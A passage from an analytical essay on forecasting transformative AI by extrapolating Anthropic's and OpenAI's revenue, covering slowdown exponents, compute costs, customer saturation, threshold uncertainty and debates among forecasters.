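| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

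Growth fell steadily through 2025, in what looked like a typical slowdown. Then the growth rate nearly tripled, and the run rate rose from $14 billion on 12 February 2026 to $30 billion on 6 April, according to the announcements that Willison quotes. Third-quarter growth of 47 percent is almost the same as the rate just before that jump.

Price cuts explain a small part of the latest slowdown. They reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding that back would raise growth only from 47 to 52 percent, and even that adjustment is too large, because lower prices probably brought in some extra usage.

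The company warns in its prospectus that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate" as the market matures. That is weak evidence of a slowdown, since companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders cannot later claim to have been misled. The accounts are better evidence about growth.

Anthropic's yearly revenue totals still show hardly any slowdown. Revenue grew 9.4x in 2024, from $41 million to $386 million, and 11.9x in 2025. Even if sales stay at October's level for the rest of 2026, the year's total will be about $53.5 billion, 11.7x that of 2025. A forecaster who used only yearly figures would not see a slowdown until the 2027 total.

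### Fitting the slowdown exponent

The slowdown exponent can be estimated by plotting growth rate against revenue on logarithmic scales and drawing a line through the points. The exponent is the line's slope with its sign reversed. The table gives the estimate for different parts of the record, and its last column shows when the common example would reach $10 trillion under each exponent.

| Revenue series | Growth rates in the fit | Exponent (a) | Common example reaches $10 trillion after |
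|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, January 2024 to August 2026 | 3 | −0.2 | 2.7 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, January to October 2026 | 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 44 to 63 years |
| Anthropic, first to fourth quarter of 2025 | 3 | 0.55 | 19 years |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.6 years |
| Anthropic, first to third quarter of 2026 | 2 | 1.3 | About 300 years |
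| Anthropic, first quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 6 | 0.05 | 4.7 years |

The estimates of the exponent range from strong acceleration to growth slower than linear. An exponent above 1 means that the dollar increase is shrinking, as it did when Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third. The estimate of 1.3 uses only two growth rates, and a line passes through any two points exactly, so the fit is no test of the formula. Adding one earlier quarter lowers the exponent to 0.5. All six growth rates together give an exponent close to zero, which means constant exponential growth, but the points lie so far from the line that this estimate is no more trustworthy.

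Forecasts based on these fits would have been far off. Someone who fitted the 2025 figures in January 2026 would have found an exponent of 0.55, close to Erdil's 0.51, and projected about $4.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Actual revenue was 3.5 times that. Someone who fitted the accelerating quarters in July 2026 would have projected about $93 billion for the same quarter, more than five times the actual figure.

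More quarters of data would help only if the growth rate depended on revenue alone, as it does in the formula. Anthropic's growth, however, seems to have jumped when its products improved. If so, a forecaster would learn more from asking why growth slowed between the jumps and whether there will be more of them than from fitting the curve.

### What the fourth quarter can show

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. Thezvi sees the third quarter as a temporary slump, when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and usage may have dipped seasonally. Growth in the monthly run rate rose from about 4 percent in September to 14 percent in October.

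A recovery in monthly growth may not show up in the quarterly accounts, though. The run rate of $81 billion describes October's sales, and the quarter's revenue is about a quarter of the average run rate over its three months. (The same method gives the right answer for the third quarter. The run rate was $65 billion in July and $71 billion in September, and the midpoint of $68 billion matches booked revenue of $67.8 billion at an annual rate.)

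| Monthly growth in November and December | Fourth-quarter revenue | Growth on the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20.3 billion | 19% |
| 4%, as in September | $21.1 billion | 24% |
| 14%, as in October | $23.2 billion | 37% |
| 22% | $24.9 billion | 47% |

Even if October's fast pace continued, quarterly growth would fall again because September was so weak. Readers of the next accounts could mistake this for a worsening slowdown. The run rate at the end of December would be more informative. It would be about $105 billion at October's pace and $88 billion at September's. National Law Review (2026) warned of a similar confusion because the prospectus put October's run-rate revenue beside accounts that end in September.

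### Computing power

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on computing until the third quarter of 2026, which cannot go on indefinitely. Computing cost 251 percent of sales in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That works out to about $0.9 billion and $5.5 billion. Computing spending rose about sixfold while revenue rose 31-fold, so revenue per dollar of computing rose about fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending and higher revenue per dollar contributed almost equally to revenue growth.

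In early 2025, Erdil found that the AI industry earned about as much per chip as it had when ChatGPT was released. Anthropic's accounts show that the company has since departed from this pattern, although its costs also include training new models, which it could spread over far more sales.

Revenue has limited room to keep growing faster than computing spending. If computing fell from 48 percent of revenue to 10 percent, revenue could grow less than fivefold without extra spending on computing, and competitors would probably force prices down long before then. Once computing's share stopped falling, revenue could grow only as fast as computing spending, which rose about 4x a year over the period. If Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from its past 10x or more a year to 4x, it would still be faster than in the common example.

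The trend reversed in the third quarter. Computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, bringing the total to nearly $19 billion. Nearly $9 billion of that came in the first half, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so the third quarter cost about $10 billion, or nearly 60 percent of revenue. Anthropic blames its operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term deals. For example, it has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips, though it can leave the deal from early 2027.

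A shortage of computing can slow revenue growth because Anthropic may have to turn customers away or ration their use, and may have to serve them with chips that would otherwise train its next model. Since revenue, computing and better AI each help increase the others, a shortfall in one can also hold back the rest. Anthropic warns that its suppliers depend on outside financing, and that capacity could arrive late or not at all if they can't get it. Burnham made a similar point about OpenAI, whose deals with chip makers implied about $1.3 trillion of spending within a decade. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, it will probably have to build fewer data centres.

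Anthropic's contracts imply a rough minimum for its revenue growth to 2030. The company has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Nearly half is due before the end of 2030, including about $70 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That leaves roughly $370 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $114 billion a year. If computing takes 48 to 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $200 billion to $240 billion a year in that period. Starting from $81 billion, that requires growth of only 1.4x to 1.5x a year.

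The path is a minimum, because Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts. According to the National Law Review, the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments. But meeting the company's firm commitments does not require growth anywhere near its recent rate.

### Customers and prices

A market can also slow because customers have bought most of what they want. Burnham estimated in October 2025 that near-term AI products could bring in $220 billion a year. He assumed that tasks people can do remotely make up about 20 percent of the world's $110 trillion GDP, that AI would make those tasks 10 percent more productive, and that AI sellers would keep 10 percent of the gain. Exponential View's count of the whole generative AI market was close to that by August 2026.

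So either the market was close to saturation or his assumptions were too low. He called them speculative and applied them only to OpenAI's existing and near-term products. The coding agents that took off in 2026 were much better than the products on sale when he wrote. The $220 billion limit is proportional to each assumption, so it would be $660 billion for AI that raised productivity by 30 percent.

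Most of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers. Financial Express reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which normally means that last year's customers now spend nine times as much. Total revenue rose about thirteenfold over twelve months, so those customers would account for roughly 70 percent of current revenue. Spending cannot keep rising this fast for long. A firm that spent 0.5 percent of its payroll on Claude and raised that ninefold every year would be spending more on Claude than on payroll within two and a half years.

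Some companies are already limiting their engineers' AI use after a short-lived craze for using as much as possible, according to Hindustan Times, which also says that Meta and Microsoft are steering staff towards in-house tools. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's top five customers brought in about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic lost all five, replacing that revenue would take about ten weeks of growth at the third quarter's pace, so the concentration matters less than it seems unless growth slows further.

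A forecaster of total AI revenue has to separate customers who spend less from customers who switch supplier. Customers who move from Anthropic to OpenAI slow Anthropic's growth without slowing the industry's. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about 13 percent of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, against 8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after Astra's launch and that its annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, so switching between the two probably does not explain the whole slowdown. Customers who move to free models that they can run themselves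 do reduce the industry's revenue. These open models handled more than half of developers' text traffic on the platform Vercel in August, up from 13 percent in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

When prices are falling, a slowdown in usage growth slows revenue growth by a larger proportion. According to Morningstar data in the same article, the price of processing text fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, a continuous rate of about −1.9 a year. In these terms, revenue growth is usage growth plus price growth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is growing 7.5x a year, a rate of 2.0, so if this price decline applied to all their sales, their usage would have to be growing at a rate of 3.9. If that rate then fell by a quarter, to 2.9, the revenue growth rate would fall by half, to about 2.8x a year.

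This exaggerates the effect, because the two laboratories' customers often buy expensive new models whose prices fall less than average, and because people use AI more as it gets cheaper. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, argues that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. It is uncertain how long usage can keep growing that fast.

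### New capabilities

The best argument against a lasting slowdown is that AI revenue growth has already recovered from earlier slowdowns. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 took it to $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth then slowed to 3x in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents caused a similar burst when they became good enough, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The quarterly accounts fit this explanation well. Growth was high after Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025, slowed through the year, jumped after Opus 4.5 and slowed again.

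If each burst comes from a new capability, the third quarter of 2026 is the end of one adoption curve and is little evidence about the next. You and Bye suggest that agents able to take on large projects, or to automate office work beyond programming, could start another. Such products would also open larger markets, since FutureSearch estimated the total pay of American software engineers at $229 billion a year, about a thirtieth of the American remote-work wages in Erdil's calculation.

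More than 80 percent of one recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. This is ambiguous evidence for the argument, because customers may have bought the new models for what they could newly do, or may have moved existing work to the latest version. In the second case, new models protect revenue from competitors without adding to it. Growth in the number of customers and in their use of new kinds of product would be better evidence. More than half of Anthropic's larger customers used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter, compared with about 30 percent at the end of 2025.

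AI could also bring the next capability forward by speeding up AI research. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Thezvi reads the prospectus as making this feedback loop the core of the business plan, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. Revenue growth fell by two thirds in the same quarter, so the loop is not yet visible in revenue. The drop is not strong evidence against the loop, because models take months to train and customers take longer to adopt them.

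Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow the development and release of more powerful models. If new capabilities drive revenue, deliberately releasing them more slowly would lower growth even with plenty of demand and computing power. A forecaster who expects companies or governments to act on such calls should expect longer gaps between adoption curves.

### Revenue as a function of capability

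The AI Futures Project builds the link between capability and revenue into its forecasts. Its rule of a tenfold rise in the leading company's revenue for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives the formula

R = R₀ × 10^((C − C₀)/15),

where C is the index score and C₀ is the score at the start. The project estimates that the index is rising by 15 points a year, so the rule gives growth of 10x a year. If a shortage of data centres slowed the index to 10 points a year, revenue would grow 4.6x, and at 5 points it would grow 2.2x. If AI research sped up so much that the index gained 20 points a year, revenue would grow more than 20x. Slower and faster growth both follow from what happens to AI, and the forecaster doesn't have to choose a slowdown exponent.

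The forecasters nevertheless use median growth rates of 5x to 7x a year. They think Anthropic's tenfold growth will soon slow. They also know that the rule leaves out other things that raised revenue, such as changes in the share of chips that AI companies use to serve customers and in their profit margins on that service. Revenue also may not keep rising by the same factor for each point. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, growth of 5x to 7x means that each tenfold rise in revenue takes about 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

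OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew fiftyfold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, an average of about 4.4x a year, which supports a lower figure than 10x. If the index rose 15 points a year throughout, combined revenue rose tenfold for every 23 points. Anthropic's own revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points, but some of that growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which can't be repeated.

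Since the end of July, Anthropic's run rate has grown at only about 2.4x a year, less than half the bottom of the project's range. This slowdown has lasted three months, roughly as long as the lull at the end of 2025, so the forecast could still turn out right. To grow 5x over the year ending in July 2027, Anthropic would need to reach a run rate of $325 billion, four times its October run rate.

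## What an uncertain threshold does to a forecast

A forecaster who can't choose between the proposed thresholds can give each one a probability and calculate when revenue would reach it. The resulting spread of dates is narrow and even if revenue grows at a constant rate, but has a long tail of late dates if growth slows.

### A range of thresholds in the common example

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from $100 billion to $10 trillion, Larsen's range. It then has a 50 percent chance of being below $1 trillion, and is as likely to be between $1 trillion and $2 trillion as between $5 trillion and $10 trillion. The table shows how long revenue in the common example takes to reach the threshold. In the third column the growth rate falls by 30 percent each time revenue doubles, and in the last column each growth model has a 50 percent chance of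 being correct.

| Chance that revenue has reached the threshold | Constant 3x a year | Slowing growth | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 25% | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% (median) | 2.1 years | 4.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 75% | 3.1 years | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 3.8 years | 13.2 years | 10.0 years |
| 100% | 4.2 years | 17.1 years | 17.1 years |
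| Average wait | 2.1 years | 5.5 years | 3.8 years |

At constant growth, the dates are spread evenly from September 2026 to November 2030. The chance that revenue crosses the threshold in any period is its log growth in that period divided by ln(100), or 4.61, the width of the threshold range on a log scale. Tripling is log growth of 1.10, so revenue that triples every year covers 24 percent of the range each year. On the slowing path, revenue covers 19 percent in the first year and less than 4 percent in the tenth. The average wait on that path is a year and a half longer than the median because revenue takes a very long time to reach a few of the high thresholds.

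The half-and-half forecast has a median of April 2029, between the two models' medians of October 2028 and September 2030. By November 2030 the constant model has passed every threshold in the range, so the remaining 24 percent of the probability comes entirely from the slowing model, spread over the next 13 years. The chance of a crossing falls at that point from about 15 percent a year to less than 4 percent. This drop is implausibly sudden. It occurs because the range ends abruptly at $10 trillion, and a range that tapered off would smooth it out.

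The two models would not stay equally likely for long, because by September 2028 one projects about twice as much revenue as the other.

The ends of the range are also guesses. The next table moves each end up tenfold in turn.

| Range of thresholds | Median, constant 3x | Median, slowing | Average, slowing | Longest wait, slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 years | 4.0 years | 5.5 years | 17 years |
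| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 3.1 years | 8.7 years | 9.3 years | 17 years |
| $100 billion to $100 trillion | 3.1 years | 8.7 years | 15.1 years | 60 years |

Either change delays the median by one year if growth is constant and by almost five years if it slows. If growth slows, the average depends mostly on the top of the range, where forecasters have the least evidence, so the median is safer to quote.

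The logarithmic scale is also a choice. If every dollar amount from $100 billion to $10 trillion were equally likely, half the probability would lie above $5 trillion, and the median wait would be 3.6 years at constant growth and 11.5 years with the slowdown. A logarithmic scale suits the published thresholds because they differ by multiples, but a range alone doesn't determine a forecast, which also depends on how probability is spread across that range.

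Passing a possible threshold without a transformation is also evidence about where the threshold lies. Suppose revenue triples each year for two years, reaching $900 billion, and the economy looks much as before. That rules out every threshold below $900 billion. The median of the remaining thresholds is $3 trillion, which revenue would reach in October 2029, a year later than the original median date. On the slowing path, revenue would be $435 billion in September 2028. Ruling out the thresholds below that would move the median date from September 2030 to May 2033.

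### Low thresholds and high thresholds

A low threshold needs only a short extrapolation, so its date is fairly reliable, but reaching it may mean little. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests a low threshold: the point when AI coding revenue is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. FutureSearch puts the combined income of American software engineers alone at $229 billion a year. Total revenue in the common example reaches that amount in June 2027 at constant growth and in August 2027 with the slowdown, so the choice of growth model hardly matters. The real date would be later, because coding is only part of total revenue and the world's programmers earn more than America's. Even then, the crossing would be evidence about programming, a small part of the economy.

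A $10 trillion threshold would say much more about the economy, but revenue has to triple for 4.2 years to reach it on the constant path. One rule of thumb, sometimes called Lindy's law, gives a rough idea of how likely that is. Someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In formula form, a trend that has lasted t years survives another s years with probability

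t ÷ (t + s).

From the start of 2023 to September 2026, about 3.7 years, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at least tripled every year. The rule gives a 64 percent chance that the tripling lasts until revenue reaches $1 trillion, 47 percent for $10 trillion and 37 percent for $100 trillion. When Greenblatt made his own estimate in 2025, the tripling had lasted two and a half years and needed to last about 3.7 more. The rule would have given a 40 percent chance of that, close to his figure of roughly 35 percent.

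Critics point out that the rule ignores whatever else a forecaster knows. A driver who has covered 100 metres should not expect to cover another 100 if there is a wall ten metres ahead. The supply of chips could be a similar limit on AI revenue. Greenblatt expected AI companies to run out of spare capacity at chip factories around 2029. In the common example, revenue rises from $1.3 trillion to $3.9 trillion during that year, so it passes a $1 trillion threshold before the shortage begins but would have to reach a $10 trillion threshold afterwards.

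A low threshold is more informative if the forecaster adds a condition about growth. One participant in a debate about these forecasts assumed that the world's knowledge work is worth about $35 trillion a year and that the value of AI is about six times its revenue, which gives a threshold of about $6 trillion. But he would treat $1 trillion to $3 trillion as fairly strong evidence if revenue was still growing strongly, because customers take time to adopt what already exists. Revenue is tripling every year when it passes $1 trillion on the constant path, but growing by only 40 percent on the slowing path, so that revenue might satisfy him on only one of the paths.

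### The circularity objection

The critic who called Larsen's argument circular broke it into four steps:

1. Anthropic's revenue is growing tenfold every year.
2. If that continues, the company will soon earn $10 trillion a year.
3. No company can earn $10 trillion a year without AGI.
4. Therefore Anthropic will build AGI.

The critic then applied the same reasoning to a puppy that had doubled in size over a few weeks. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will become larger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. Only a mutant could grow that large, so the puppy must be a mutant.

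One reply was that people have good reason to expect puppies to stop growing because they have seen so many grown dogs, but they have no such record for AI. On this view, a critic has to dispute a premise, most obviously the premise that tenfold growth will last. Kokotajlo gave a reason to doubt that one. He expected Anthropic's computing power to roughly triple in both 2027 and 2028, so for revenue to grow tenfold in each of those years, revenue per unit of computing would also have to roughly triple each year.

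The critic agreed that AI differs from a puppy but had a narrower complaint. If earning $10 trillion requires AGI, the chance that Anthropic earns that much by 2028 can't exceed the chance that AGI exists by then. Someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 5 percent chance has to give the revenue 5 percent or less, and will conclude that the trend is going to break. Another participant argued that "without AGI the trend will break" and "if the trend doesn't break, there will be AGI" are logically equivalent, so a person who already accepts one learns nothing from the other.

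A defender answered that the argument is better without the word AGI, with the claim being only that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a couple of years if it keeps growing at its present rate. The critic accepted this version.

Revenue is still evidence after this exchange, though weaker evidence than Larsen's dates suggest. Past revenue growth can change a sceptic's mind even if the projection can't. Suppose someone gives AGI by some date a 10 percent chance, and thinks growth like Anthropic's was three times as likely in a world heading for AGI by then as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, they should raise that chance to 25 percent. The factor of three is invented, and someone who thinks useful but limited software would sell just as fast should use a factor of one and stay at 10 percent. The disagreement is therefore about what sort of technology produces such growth,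 which extrapolation can't settle.

An extrapolation also becomes less reliable the further it runs past its record. A sceptic in a similar debate cited Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain whose revenue grew about 16 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. At that pace it would overtake today's American economy in about 60 years, yet nobody expects the chain to invent AGI. That projection is absurd largely because the trend would have to hold for about twenty times as long as the record behind it. In the common example, AI revenue needs about four more years to reach $10 trillion, roughly as long as its record so far. The sceptic's comparison gets weaker each year that AI revenue growth continues.

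The early end of Larsen's range is also circular, which the critic didn't mention. Larsen set it by judging that AGI within the year was unlikely, so the earliest date his calculation gives, the end of 2026, follows from that assumption.

### The same revenue reached quickly or slowly

Some of Larsen's readers doubted even the premise that earning $10 trillion would require AGI, which the objection leaves in place. Kokotajlo at first defended the premise, arguing that Anthropic would have to deploy Claude in almost every industry to earn that much, and that lacking any major skill would shut Claude out of the work that depends on it. Another reader gave the counterexample of an AI that excels only in fields such as engineering, medicine and law, on which the world may already spend about $10 trillion a year.

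Kokotajlo conceded that AI similar to today's might reach $10 trillion in revenue after another decade of adoption, and he proposed limiting the argument to the next two years or so. He thought a company that reached that figure by 2029 would need AI that could replace professionals directly.

After this concession, different dates for reaching $10 trillion no longer necessarily refer to the same event. In the common example, revenue reaches $10 trillion in November 2030 at constant growth, after 4.2 years, and in October 2043 with the slowdown, after 17. The earlier crossing is close to what Kokotajlo would count as a sign of AGI, though two years slower than his revised argument requires. The later one fits the slow spread of ordinary AI that he concedes is possible without AGI.

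The spread of dates from a range of thresholds needs correcting for the same reason. On the slowing path, revenue takes more than ten years to reach any threshold above about $4 trillion. Those thresholds carry 20 percent of the probability in the slowing forecast and 10 percent in the half-and-half one. If a crossing that takes more than a decade is weak evidence about AGI, the forecaster should report the half-and-half forecast's 10 percent as the chance that revenue can't date transformative AI. Transformative AI could still arrive in those years, but the forecaster would need another way to date it.

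You and Bye distinguish revenue growth that comes from improving models from growth that comes from more customers adopting existing ones. They expect adoption to slow markedly after a few years, while improvement can keep adding revenue as long as it continues. Fast growth at high revenue is therefore better evidence of improving models than high revenue alone.

### How far forecasters trust the method

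Greenblatt and Erdil both extrapolate revenue to estimate when remote work will be automated, but they draw almost opposite conclusions. Erdil calls revenue probably the most reliable trend available. He points out that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, and that people who expect AGI within a few years seem to be extrapolating from a subjective sense of how impressive the models are. Extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would put automation a century or more away. Extrapolating revenue at its current growth rate puts it roughly a decade away, and since Erdil expects growth to slow, he uses the trend to argue against very short forecasts.

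Greenblatt doesn't much like revenue extrapolation, but he thinks someone should do a more careful version. In his view, it shows that very large changes within four years are at least plausible. It can't rule out an arbitrarily distant median date, because progress might slow.

Greenblatt and Erdil differ less in their probabilities than in their conclusions. Greenblatt's 35 percent and the 30 percent that Erdil gives to automation within ten years refer to different events, but both give the trend about a one-in-three chance of continuing unbroken. Greenblatt thinks most of the growth comes from improving technology, unlike growth along a normal product's adoption curve, so he sees no particular reason for a slowdown until investment or chips run out. Erdil, however, expects AI to slow as other large industries have.

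AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extended frontier AI revenue of about $20 billion at 4.1x a year to reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group prefers to model AI capabilities, because revenue trends change often and it wants to forecast what changes them. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, said in a discussion of the model that fast-growing start-ups normally slow down, so a constant growth rate is a bad default. But he added that a forecaster who relied on their history would conclude that AGI never arrives, since none of them has grown to the size of the world economy.

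By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was dating its automated coder in three ways, using revenue, the programmers' speed-up, and the length of tasks that AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the revenue level that each forecaster guesses for the automated coder can reflect a prior belief about the date, as Larsen's lower end did. The group acknowledges that it may have unknowingly picked inputs that confirmed its existing views.

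One of the three forecasters adjusted for the model's overconfidence. The combined model gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60 and 80 percent to allow for mistakes and omissions. A revenue forecast should be widened at least as much, because both its growth model and its threshold are uncertain.

### What a forecaster should state

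A date extrapolated from revenue is hard to judge unless the forecast specifies the revenue counted, the threshold, and the growth rate expected when revenue crosses it. "OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate will pass $1 trillion in October 2028 while still tripling every year" includes all three. Readers can check this forecast against published figures before then, because it requires a run rate of about $300 billion by September 2027. AI Futures Project states that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, and revenue forecasters should say whether they assume the same.

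The table lists the three items for some published extrapolations. Its last column gives the delay if the threshold rises by 10 percent, which depends almost entirely on how fast revenue is growing when it reaches the threshold.

| Forecast | Revenue counted | Threshold | Growth at the crossing | Delay if the threshold rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, upper end | Leading AI company | $10 trillion | 10x a year | 2 weeks |
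| AI Futures Project | Frontier AI companies | $100 trillion | 4.1x a year | 3.5 weeks |
| Greenblatt | AI companies' US revenue | $600 billion | 3x a year | 1 month |
| You and Bye | OpenAI and Anthropic | World GDP | 3x a year | 1 month |
| Erdil, no slowdown | Nvidia | $20 trillion | 1.8x to 2x a year | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Erdil, middle path | Nvidia | $20 trillion | About 5% a year | 2 years |

Erdil doesn't state the growth rate in the last row, but it follows from starting his middle path at Nvidia's January 2025 revenue and 78 percent growth. On that path, when AI finished automating remote work, Nvidia's revenue would be growing about as fast as the world economy normally does in dollar terms. Yet Erdil expects broad automation to make the economy grow much faster, which should raise spending on chips well before the last remote job is automated. If he is right, the curve should bend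 upwards before revenue reaches $20 trillion, so the date it gives for that threshold is probably too late.
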